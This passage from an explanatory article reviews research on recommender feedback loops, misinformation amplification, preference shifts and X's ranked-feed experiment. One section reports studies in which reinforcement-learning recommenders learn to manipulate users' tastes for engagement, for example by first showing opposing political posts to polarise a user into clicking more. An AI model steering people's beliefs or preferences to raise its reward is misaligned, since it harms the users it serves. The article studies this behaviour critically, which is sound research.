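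Mansoury and colleagues then ran 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining on a million film ratings from the website MovieLens. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three methods they tested. Women had contributed about a quarter of the ratings. Their recorded mix of genres drifted further from its starting point than men's did, towards the population average, which men's ratings dominated. This drift was in the system's record of their tastes, since the simulation did not include changes in their actual tastes.

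Assumptions about how people respond can make such a loop look stronger than it is. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) assumed that users accept every recommended film and give it exactly the rating the model predicted. Each retraining therefore confirmed the model's guesses. Even so, the variety of the recommended films, measured as the average distance between their descriptive tags, fell only from 6.75 to 6.30 after ten rounds of 100 films each. This 7% drop is statistically clear but modest for users who had accepted a thousand recommendations.

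### The diversity paradox

Some researchers have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied, which is known as the diversity paradox. Suppose ten shoppers each spend nearly all their money on a different favourite product, and a recommender then leads all of them to spend half their money on coffee. Each shopper's spending is now more evenly divided, but coffee has gone from almost nothing to half of all sales.

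Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulations based on Amazon purchase histories. Their follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), used both Amazon purchases and listening records from the music service Last.fm. The team simulated two years of activity, retrained eight recommenders every month, and varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, where 0 means that purchases are spread evenly across products and values near 1 mean that a few products account for nearly all of them.

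At the end of the two years, individual users' consumption was generally more even at high adoption rates than at low ones, slightly so on Amazon and strongly so on Last.fm. Collective concentration on Amazon rose with adoption. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one of these runs, the best-selling item, coffee, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%. On Last.fm, collective concentration changed little. ItemKNN, which recommends items that share buyers or listeners with a user's past choices, even increased the reach of obscure artists.

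Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory, because individual diversity fell month after month within each run, whatever the adoption rate. But it also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused the decline in those runs. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of the options from products popular with everyone and 40% from the user's own past purchases. Under that rule, buying a product makes it more likely to be bought again, even without a recommender.

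The paradox still appears when runs with different adoption rates are compared at the same date, which better isolates the recommender's contribution. But the gain may be less than it sounds, because on Last.fm, SpectralCF mostly led users to divide their listening more evenly among artists they already played, and they discovered few new ones.

These simulations cover films, shopping and music rather than news, and none of them labels items as true or false. Concentrating exposure on popular items increases exposure to misleading content only if the popular items are more misleading than the items they displace.

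### Which methods recommend more falsehoods

Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, tested this directly. They collected the posting histories of 2,921 Twitter users who had shared false claims about COVID-19, and matched the posts to a list of claims that fact-checkers had rated false. They then compared several ways of generating recommendations:

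- A popularity method recommends the most-shared items to everyone.
- User-based neighbour methods recommend what people with similar histories shared.
- Item-based neighbour methods, such as ItemKNN, recommend items with overlapping audiences.
- Matrix factorisation, like X's retrieval model, matches users with items by comparing lists of numbers, here called factors.

All but the first are forms of collaborative filtering, which relies on patterns in who interacted with what and ignores the content.

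In one version of the test, Fernández and colleagues trimmed each user's history until falsehoods made up 20% of it. The popularity method then filled almost every recommendation slot with falsehoods, matrix factorisation filled more than 90%, and item-based neighbours filled 12–14%. With the untrimmed histories, where falsehoods were rare, the popularity method no longer stood out. Matrix factorisation reached at most 8%, user-based neighbours 6% and item-based neighbours 2%.

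The trimming explains much of this difference. It cut the collection from about a million items to 28,000, which averaged fewer than 1.2 shares each, so most ordinary posts appeared in only one user's history each. Falsehoods tended to appear in more histories because the researchers had found their users by looking for people who shared the same few hundred false tweets, so falsehoods were very likely to be the most popular items left. The 90% figures show what popularity-driven methods do once falsehoods are popular. This does happen on social media, but the figures don't show how often.

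Small design choices also affected the share of falsehoods. With the trimmed histories, falsehoods made up about 5% of user-based recommendations when the method used ten neighbours and 24% when it used a hundred, because averaging over more people moves the recommendations closer to overall popularity. Raising the number of factors in matrix factorisation from 20 to 100 reduced falsehoods slightly in the trimmed data, from 99.7% to 90.7%, but increased them in the untrimmed data, from 1.5% to 7.7%.

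Fernández and colleagues also ran one extra turn of the loop on the trimmed data, retraining as if every user had accepted the top three recommendations. Under the user-based method, the share of falsehoods rose from 21% to 36%. When they trained the same method on histories that included matrix factorisation's recommendations, the share rose to 76%. A platform that switches to a safer method may therefore carry over much of the old method's bias in its training data. The test covered only one extra turn and assumed users accepted all three recommendations, so it can't show where the process would level off.

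Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, used two collections of news shared on Twitter, one about politics and one about health. They didn't change the proportion of falsehoods in either collection, and they got a different ranking of methods. Collaborative filtering recommended more misinformation than the popularity method, a content-based method that matched the text of articles, or a network-based method that used follower links. Compared with random selection, however, collaborative filtering barely amplified misinformation, and the other three methods reduced it. The proportion of misinformation in collaborative filtering's lists was also roughly the same as in users' past sharing.

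Pathak and colleagues also simulated what happens after people see the recommendations, treating everyone who received a false story as a potential source and letting it spread along follower links. The order changed again, and the popularity and network-based methods now contributed most to the spread. A likely reason is that a popularity method recommends few false stories but shows each one to nearly everyone, so each starts with a huge audience. *Analyzing the Interplay between Diversity of News Recommendations* (2024) supports this explanation, since it found that popularity and network-based methods gave less diverse recommendations and led to more spread. The content-based method recommended little misinformation, but it was significantly worse than collaborative filtering at predicting what users would share next.

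Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, simulated a network of 200 users, including bots and influencers, over 600 rounds of posting and sharing. On average, 48% of users had recently engaged with a falsehood under popularity-based recommendation, compared with 40% under both random recommendation and user-based neighbours, 27% under item-based neighbours and 26% under a content-based method. The popularity result partly reflects the simulation's setup, because the researchers gave false posts 50% more initial engagement than true ones. They also based the proportions of bots, followers and misinformation on their own impressions of social media, because they lacked published figures.

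Their most surprising result is that item-based neighbours did so well, since Pathak and colleagues had found them among the methods that recommended the most misinformation. Hornig, Pera and Scholtes (2024), who compared video recommendation methods in *Misinformation in Video Recommendations*, also consider neighbour-based and neural methods promising.

### What carries over to real platforms

These studies agree on little about which family of methods is safest. Content-based methods did well in both comparisons that included them. Popularity methods did badly whenever falsehoods were already popular, which is almost true by definition. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how common falsehoods are in the data, who shares them, and whether the researchers count recommendations or the sharing that follows.

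A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, as Chaney and colleagues did for convergence without any change in preferences. It can also show which assumptions the effect depends on, without exposing anyone to falsehoods. But it can't show how large the effect is on X or TikTok, or whether it exists there at all. Real platforms combine several recommendation methods, remove some posts, and constantly replace old material with new. Their users also search, ignore most of what they see, and sometimes leave. Measuring the effect on a platform requires audits and experiments on that platform.

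### Exploration and correction for exposure

Engineers have two main ways to weaken the loop. The first is exploration, which means giving some slots to items the model wouldn't otherwise choose, to learn how people respond to them. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes bandit algorithms, which add a controlled amount of randomness and balance learning about uncertain items against showing proven ones.

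Exploratory posts make the feed less engaging right away. If they fill 5% of slots and attract half the usual engagement, total engagement falls by 2.5%. Platforms also need to show posts many times to detect small differences between them. To tell a 5.5% click rate from a 5% one with reasonable confidence, a platform would need to show each post about 31,000 times, which is more than most posts are ever shown. More ambitious methods plan over long sequences of recommendations, but they need so much live interaction that, according to *Recommender Systems*, they may take too long to become useful.

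Exploration also exposes people to whatever items are available to recommend. In tests by Fernández and colleagues, random recommendation usually showed people the fewest falsehoods, because few of the available items were false. But it was among the worst methods on the data used by Pathak and colleagues.

The second remedy, propensity correction, changes how the model learns from the log without changing the feed. It divides each click by the probability that the system would show the item. In the two-video example, the first video had a 90% chance of appearing at each of 1,000 requests and the second had a 10% chance. The corrected click totals are 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 and 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50, so the false difference in appeal disappears.

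This weighting adds noise, because each click on the rarely shown video now counts as ten and one accidental tap raises its total from 50 to 60. The method also requires the platform to record the probability of every display, and it can't correct for items that had no chance of appearing, so in practice it depends on some exploration. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that this kind of weighting made simulated users better off and less alike under repeated retraining, but they left a full study to later work.

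Both remedies help the platform estimate more accurately what people will click on, but not what is true. In the urn with equal click rates, they would prevent one post from getting most of the exposure by luck. In the urn where viewers click on the misleading post 10% more often, the remedies would reveal that advantage, and a platform that ranked by expected clicks would then put the misleading post first immediately rather than after billions of clicks.

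## How repeated recommendations change what users want

Feeds may also change people's tastes. Someone who enjoys a video about a miracle cure may become more eager to watch another, so a recommender that keeps supplying such videos may help create the interest it is meant to measure. Chaney and colleagues' simulation showed that narrower viewing alone doesn't prove this, and platforms can't observe interest directly, so most research on changing tastes relies on mathematical models.

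### A model of growing interest

Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in each item as a number, μ, which is positive for items the user likes and negative for items they dislike. An item can be a single video or a whole category, such as health news. At each step, the system recommends some items, and the user clicks or ignores them depending on their current interest. The system then updates its estimates, and the user's interest in the displayed items changes. In the simulated version, the chance of a click is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance.

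In the simplest case, one item appears at every step and interest follows a fixed rule:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) × μₜ + b

Here k is the growth rate per step and b is a constant push up or down. If k is 0.05, b is 0 and the user starts with an interest of 0.2, the interest after t steps is 0.2 × 1.05^t:

| Steps | Interest | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.68 | 66% |
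| 50 | 2.29 | 91% |
| 100 | 26.3 | over 99.9% |

Little changes in the first ten steps, but by the fiftieth a slight liking has become a strong one. A user who starts with a slight dislike, at −0.2, moves just as far the other way, and their chance of clicking falls from 45% to 9%.

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k instead of growing. With k at −0.05 and b still 0, an interest of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.015 after 50 steps. The model doesn't determine which value of k describes real people, so experiments are still needed to find out whether repetition strengthens an interest.

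### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Writing ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ for the total distance moved across all items, they define two versions, each of which must hold with probability 1:

- Weak degeneracy, lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞, means that the distance will exceed any limit at some point, though it may shrink again afterwards.
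- Strong degeneracy, lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞, means that the distance will exceed any limit and eventually stay above it.

They then prove a theorem about each, for an item that the system goes on showing forever. Let Δ be the change in interest at one step, which is partly random. Interest is weakly degenerate if there is some level m for which

P(Δ > 0) > 0 whenever μ ≥ m, and P(Δ < 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ m.

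In words, interest above the level always has some chance of rising further, and interest below it always has some chance of falling further. (The proof also needs a technical continuity condition.) Interest is strongly degenerate if, in addition, no single change is larger than a fixed size c and there is some ε > 0 for which

E[Δ] > ε when μ is large enough, and E[Δ] < −ε when μ is negative enough.

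The average change must therefore push strong likes upwards and strong dislikes downwards. Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ and doesn't come back.

The weak theorem's condition is so easy to meet that the theorem reveals almost nothing about recommenders. If a user's interest rose or fell by coin toss, regardless of what they clicked, it would still be weakly degenerate, because a random walk eventually exceeds any limit. The strong theorem does describe reinforcement, but infinite growth in interest is less dramatic than it sounds, because a measure of distance can keep growing long after the user's behaviour has stopped changing. In the table, interest grows more than tenfold between steps 50 and 100, while the chance of a click rises by only nine percentage points.

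### Which recommenders speed it up

To compare recommenders, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with 100 available items, five of which appeared at each step. A click moved the user's interest in an item by an amount δ, and ignoring the item moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. They ran five algorithms for 5,000 steps, 30 times each. From fastest to slowest degeneration, these were:

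1. The Optimal Oracle knows every item's δ and shows the five highest.
2. The Oracle knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five strongest.
3. Thompson sampling estimates each item's click rate and picks using random draws from the plausible values.
4. UCB, or upper confidence bound, gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown and tries every new item first.
5. The random recommender ignores interest altogether.

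With every algorithm except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Better knowledge of the user sped up this narrowing. Exploration, which weakens the loop in the training data, had mixed effects here. Adding a little noise to the Oracle's choices sped up degeneration, because the noise led to items that reinforced interest more strongly than its original top choices. More noise slowed degeneration down again.

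Under these dynamics, only a growing pool of items can prevent degeneration. A system that fills five slots per step for 5,000 steps makes 25,000 showings, an average of 250 for each of 100 items. The average rises without limit if the pool stays the same size or grows more slowly than the number of showings, so a system can cap the showings of every item only if new items arrive at least in proportion to the slots it fills.

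Adding new items isn't enough by itself, because the system also has to recommend them. Both oracles kept recommending the items they ranked highest, and still degenerated when five new items arrived at every step. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating at that rate. UCB and the random recommender had more or less stopped at a slower rate, at least over the 10,000 steps of the test.

Social media platforms constantly receive new posts, but these don't help meet this condition if the interest that grows is in a category rather than in individual posts. A feed could show someone a different vaccine rumour every day for a year, and in the model this would count as showing the same item 365 times.

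### When clicks reduce interest

Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item in their simulation tends to plus or minus infinity. This is true only of items with a positive δ. The average change in interest at each showing is:

E[Δ] = δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1)

At an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so interest in an item with a δ of 0.01 rises by 0.0046 on average. If δ is −0.01, interest falls by the same amount at 1 and rises by that amount at −1. Interest in an item with a negative δ therefore tends to return to zero from either side, and the strong theorem doesn't cover it. The weak theorem does, but only because a random walk can reach any value after a long enough run of luck. With steps of 0.01, interest would typically stay within about 0.1 of zero, where the chance of a click is close to 50%. About half of the simulated items had a negative δ. The order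 of the five algorithms still holds because the items that took over the feed had a positive δ.

A negative δ also roughly describes boredom, or satiation, in which consuming something makes a person want less of it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) traces research on this to at least the 1960s, starting with studies of brand loyalty. The paper models enjoyment that falls with repeated exposure and recovers during a break. A recommender that accounted for this would rotate topics to keep people clicking, which would limit how much of any one topic they saw.

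Interests can move quickly in either direction. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) describes an experiment in which an algorithm chose which of several comic series people read. Their preferences changed in less than half an hour, although standard algorithms of this type assume that preferences are fixed. But such a short experiment with comics is a poor guide to how a year of political videos would affect someone's interests. A person could easily tire of one video, or one evening's videos, while becoming more attached to the subject.

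### When liking one item spreads to others

The model's items are independent of each other, so enjoying one conspiracy video has no effect on a user's interest in a similar one. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, avoid this by representing tastes and items as arrows that can point in similar or different directions. A user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Each recommendation turns the user's arrow, *p*, towards an item they like or away from one they dislike:

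new *p* ∝ *p* + η × (affinity for *q*) × *q*

Here *q* is the item's arrow and η sets how impressionable the user is. Suppose η is 0.05 and the user starts with an affinity of 0.20 for some item. If the system recommends only that item, the affinity reaches 0.92 after 50 recommendations.

To get high ratings, a recommendation system only has to find something the user mildly likes and repeat it, because the user's tastes will shift toward it. Dean and Morgenstern call the result mode collapse, in which people who began with varied tastes converge on whichever available item was nearest to their own. The population may not split into two hostile camps, but opinions become less varied among people who started with similar views.

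Dean and Morgenstern also show how a system could avoid this. If a user's tastes lie midway between two fairly similar items, showing each half the time pulls the user equally in both directions, so their tastes stay roughly where they were. More generally, the system can show a random mix of items chosen so that the average pull is toward the user's original tastes. This requires a rich enough set of items, a good estimate of the user's original tastes, and a user who becomes less impressionable over time. Because a successful mix preserves whatever tastes the user started with, it would also maintain an existing interest in medical conspiracy theories.

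Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied whether a user and a recommender that learns from them ever reach an equilibrium. Their recommender uses matrix factorisation, and their users respond more strongly than it predicts. For example, if the system expects a moderately sensitive user to like a post with a probability of 60%, the true probability is 76%. When the system raises its estimate, the true probability rises above the new estimate too. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is a user with no preferences, and that any preference, however small, grows.

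The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on the assumption that users always react more strongly than the system predicts, however much it has learned. Under that assumption, the system's estimates can never catch up. A user whose enthusiasm levelled off would break the cycle. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) includes one such limit by anchoring people to their original opinion. For example, a user might start firmly against a policy, at −1, and see only posts in favour, at +1. If the original opinion keeps three-quarters of the weight, a user who always clicks ends up at −0.5, still opposed but less so. A user who notices the drift and gradually uses the recommendations less can return to −1.

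Kalimeris and colleagues simulated a platform where 1% of items were problematic. Users who were inclined towards those items became increasingly likely to see them, and this still happened when only 0.1% of items were problematic. Borderline items contributed to the rise, because when users liked them, the system's estimate of those users' preferences moved closer to the problematic items. If real feeds behaved this way, removing nine-tenths of the falsehoods on a platform would reduce exposure much less for the people most interested in them than for everyone else.

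Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They chose users for whom borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of videos over a week. For about 37,000 of them, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left a control group of the same size alone. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment measured what people saw and did, but not whether their tastes changed. The loop in the training data could have widened the gap between the groups even if tastes stayed the same.

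### Why planning ahead can favour changing the user

Changes in users' tastes can be a side effect of recommendation, but they can also help a system score better. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by getting better at predicting or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away the people it predicts badly.

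Whether a system uses the second route depends on how far into the future it is trained to maximise reward. A system trained only for immediate reward picks whatever is most likely to get a click now. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward over a long sequence, can favour a recommendation that does badly now if it makes later ones do better.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated this with political posts. One of their users begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, and receives 30 recommendations. Suppose, with made-up numbers for the effect, that each right-wing post annoys this user and raises their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 75%. The expected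 clicks are:

Left-wing posts only: 30 × 0.40 = 12

Seven right-wing posts, then 23 left-wing posts: (7 × 0.10) + (23 × 0.75) = 17.95

The second plan loses about two clicks during the first seven posts and gains eight over the rest. A short-sighted system would never choose it, but a system that plans over all 30 posts would, although nobody programmed it to polarise anyone. The further ahead a system plans, the less it needs to influence users to gain clicks overall. With 30 posts, starting with a single right-wing post increases total clicks if it raises the chance of later clicks by just over one percentage point. With 300 posts, a tenth of a point is enough.

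In the simulation, the system learned a similar plan. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to work out the user's politics, then mostly showed posts from the opposing side, then switched to posts the user agreed with. It used the same plan for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and did not try to change centrists, since nothing it did could change them. The plan also worked on types of user that were not included in training.

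Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts polarise people, citing research that this sometimes happens, so the simulation can't show that real users would respond this way. A much simpler system, which chose its first ten posts at random and then kept recommending from whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards without polarising users. The planning system still learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it.

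It is hard to remove a recommender system's incentive to change users' tastes without also removing its ability to plan. It needs records of how users responded in order to plan, and those records also reveal which users it has changed. One proposal is to reward the system according to a fixed model of each user's original tastes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans note that someone who became interested in politics on their own would then be stuck with an outdated feed.

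Short-sighted training isn't a reliable safeguard either. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news feed in which seeing a topic always increased interest in it. They trained 20 copies of a short-sighted recommender, regularly replacing the least accurate copies with the most accurate ones. Compared with ordinary training, this made the recommenders more accurate and users' interests shift faster and further. Copies that happened to make their users more predictable scored better, so the selection favoured them even though no copy planned ahead. Companies do something similar when they run rival versions of a feed on separate groups of users for several weeks and keep the one with the most engagement.

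*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm to users in another simulation. It scored each system's recommendations by the tastes users had when they saw them, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
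|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run planning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system scored 31% higher than the short-sighted one on the usual measure of engagement, but users got nothing of value from it when judged by their original tastes. The penalty, which used the scores in the last two columns, reversed this, but it reduced the planner's engagement by 30% and the short-sighted system's by only 8%. The size of these differences means little, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation so that a planning system would act on the incentive to change users' tastes. They included a region of tastes where users chose more predictably, and the planner moved users there.

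Their more practical contribution is a way to forecast such shifts from ordinary logs before launching a new system. The forecasts correctly ranked the planning systems with and without the penalty, although some of the scores were well off. The method also needs a baseline for how tastes would have changed anyway. Random recommendations are an imperfect baseline because, on a platform full of rumours, a random feed would change tastes too.

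### Evidence from real users

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube and Meta have both used reinforcement learning in recommendation, so the incentive to change users is relevant to real platforms. But using the method doesn't mean that a system has learned to change its users, or that doing so would make up for the lost clicks. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

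In a recent field experiment, a real recommender's behaviour changed after a temporary intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform's attempt to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

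Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos because it rarely showed them any. The campaign produced a burst of positive responses, and the system updated its estimates and went on recommending related videos. On this account, the campaign revealed existing tastes rather than changing them. A user who acquired a taste for celebrities during the campaign could leave a very similar record, but Luo and colleagues argue that comparing users with more and less earlier exposure helps to distinguish the two explanations.

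Either way, the experiment is good evidence that a short burst of exposure can alter a feed for weeks. A rumour that fills feeds during a crisis could have the same effect on people who respond to it, though the experiment used celebrity bedtime messages, which are very different from political falsehoods.

Users can also discover their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) sets out a theory in which people learn their preferences through consumption, so their choices can look inconsistent or changeable even though their preferences are stable. A company can help them learn by offering things one at a time, or hinder them by bundling things so that nothing surprises them and they keep buying based on a mistaken estimate of what they like. Someone who starts watching conspiracy videos after a recommendation may have developed a new taste or discovered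 one they already had. Click records alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the effect on exposure is the same in both.

In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants used three music recommenders of differing accuracy and rated songs from 1 to 9. Seeing the system's prediction shifted their ratings, and a prediction that they would dislike a song lowered their ratings more when they trusted the system. A recommendation can therefore change how someone judges a song they have just heard, but the study doesn't show that the change lasts, or that it builds up over hundreds of recommendations as the models assume. Experiments with slanted video recommendations are closer to the political case.

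A convincing test would randomly assign people to different feeds for months, then give everyone the same feed and measure what they chose and what they said they wanted. If the groups still differed on the same feed, the earlier feeds would have changed the users as well as the platform's estimates of them.

### Interest in a topic and belief in a claim

Even a lasting change in interest wouldn't show that anyone believed something false. Someone might watch flat-earth videos every night because they find them funny, without believing them. In Jiang and colleagues' model, μ determines only whether a person clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans say in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in a simulation where all four amount to a click probability, but misleading when applied to people.

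A growing interest in a topic can still increase exposure to misleading content. Suppose 20% of a platform's posts about vaccines are misleading and its other posts are accurate. If vaccine posts rise from 5% to 30% of someone's feed, the misleading share of the whole feed rises from 1% to 6%. If only 2% of the vaccine posts are misleading, the same growth raises the share from 0.1% to 0.6%, and nearly all of the added vaccine posts are accurate.

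## How recommendations change whom users follow

A recommendation can affect what someone sees for years without changing their tastes. If a user follows an account they found in a ranked feed, its posts keep arriving until they unfollow it, even if they later switch to the chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence of this.

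### Switching ranking on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. Gauthier and colleagues recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. 4,965 people completed surveys before and after.

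The experiment contained two tests because some participants had already been using the chronological feed. Of the 1,206 people who started on that feed, about half switched to the ranked one. Of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, X's default, about half switched to the chronological one. In each test, the people who stayed on their original feed were the comparison group.

Switching ranking on moved an index of all the questions about policy and political news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th. Switching ranking off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off test had three times as many participants, so it would very likely have detected a shift of 0.12 in the opposite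 direction. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or on hostility towards the other party.

The averages for each group show how lopsided the results were:

| Starting feed | Assigned feed | Priorities shared with Republicans | Investigations into Trump unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky | Follows conservative accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
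| Chronological | Ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed looked much like people who had used it all along. This would make sense if ranking has most of its effect early and that effect lasts. The similarity could also be partly a coincidence, since the people who started on each feed differed in other ways.

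### From recommendation to follow list

Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of the two feeds. The average post in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes, against about 2,800 in the chronological feed, along with roughly four times as many reposts and five times as many comments. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news outlets and 27% more from political activists. It also showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts, although liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds.

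The ranked feed included some posts from accounts that participants didn't follow, so they could discover new ones. After the experiment, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants. People who had switched to the ranked feed were 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Yet the ranked feed had increased posts from liberal and conservative activists by about the same amount, so the number of posts shown doesn't by itself explain which accounts gained followers.

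The new follows then changed the chronological feed. The extension saved both feeds whichever one a participant was using, so Gauthier and colleagues could check what people on the ranked feed would have seen without it. These people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The difference was 9 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 15 posts in 100 to 24. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the true increase could be anything from about a sixth to a doubling.

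Among people who started on the ranked feed, seven weeks on the chronological feed had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts they followed. They apparently kept following the same accounts as before.

### Why an off switch can miss the effect

This is an example of path dependence, in which the present state of a system depends on its history as well as its current settings. Switching ranking on has a direct effect on the feed and an indirect effect through new follows. Switching it off removes only the direct effect:

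change from switching on = direct effect + effect of new follows

change from switching off = −(direct effect)

Suppose a user's chronological feed contains 15 conservative posts in 100. The user switches to the ranked feed and follows some new accounts. Seven weeks later, the ranked feed contains 26 conservative posts in 100 (a figure made up for this example), and the chronological feed contains 24. Switching ranking on has added 11 conservative posts. If researchers now switch it off, they will record a drop of only 2 and may conclude that ranking has little effect. A comparison group that stays on the ranked feed won't reveal the mistake, because its members also followed new accounts while using that feed.

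The same blind spot appeared in the Knight First Amendment Institute's simulation, where favoured accounts gained followers and then filled the chronological feed. Path dependence could also help explain why Meta's 2020 chronological-feed experiment found no change in political attitudes.

Testing a recommendation algorithm's effect by switching it off would also miss opinions that persist after users stop seeing the posts that caused them. Gauthier and colleagues' data can't separate this persistence from the effect of continued exposure.

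Gauthier and colleagues' experiment also didn't directly test whether the effects of ranking persist after it is turned off. Nature Asia reports that the effects lasted "even after users return to a chronological feed", but no group switched ranking on and then off again. The researchers inferred persistence from people who were already using the ranked feed when the study began.

Off-switch experiments may also miss collective effects because they survey people one at a time. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then simulated a switch to a chronological feed. When all users switched, they spread their retweets over more accounts, and in every run the accounts became less divided into clusters with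 separate audiences. But the model can't create new ties between users and accounts, so it describes only how a chronological feed would redistribute attention among existing ties. It leaves out the process that Gauthier and colleagues think explains their result.

### How secure the explanation is

Random assignment makes each of the two tests sound, but not the comparison between them, because participants had chosen their starting feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained.

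Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. People who opt out of a default may care more about controlling what they see and respond more strongly when a ranking system chooses for them. If so, switching ranking off may have done nothing to most users because ranking had never affected them much. This would produce the same asymmetry even if follows had no lasting effect.

A better test would move a group of chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks, then randomly move half of them back. If the follow explanation is right, those who went back should keep many of their new accounts, and their opinions should stay closer to those of people who remained on the ranked feed. Removing the new follows for a random subset would show whether those accounts were responsible. The test is especially worth running because the asymmetry surprised the researchers. Philine Widmer,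 one of the team, told PsyPost (2026) that they had expected some effect on attitudes but not one "so clearly one-directional".

The evidence for the mechanism also comes from much smaller samples than the evidence on attitudes. Only 556 of the people who shared their follow lists had started on the chronological feed. At the end of the study, 599 people ran the browser extension, of whom about 145 had started on the chronological feed if their mix of starting feeds matched the full sample's. Sharing follow lists and running the extension were both voluntary. The change in follow lists is plausible and statistically significant, but the data are too limited to determine how much of the change in attitudes it caused.

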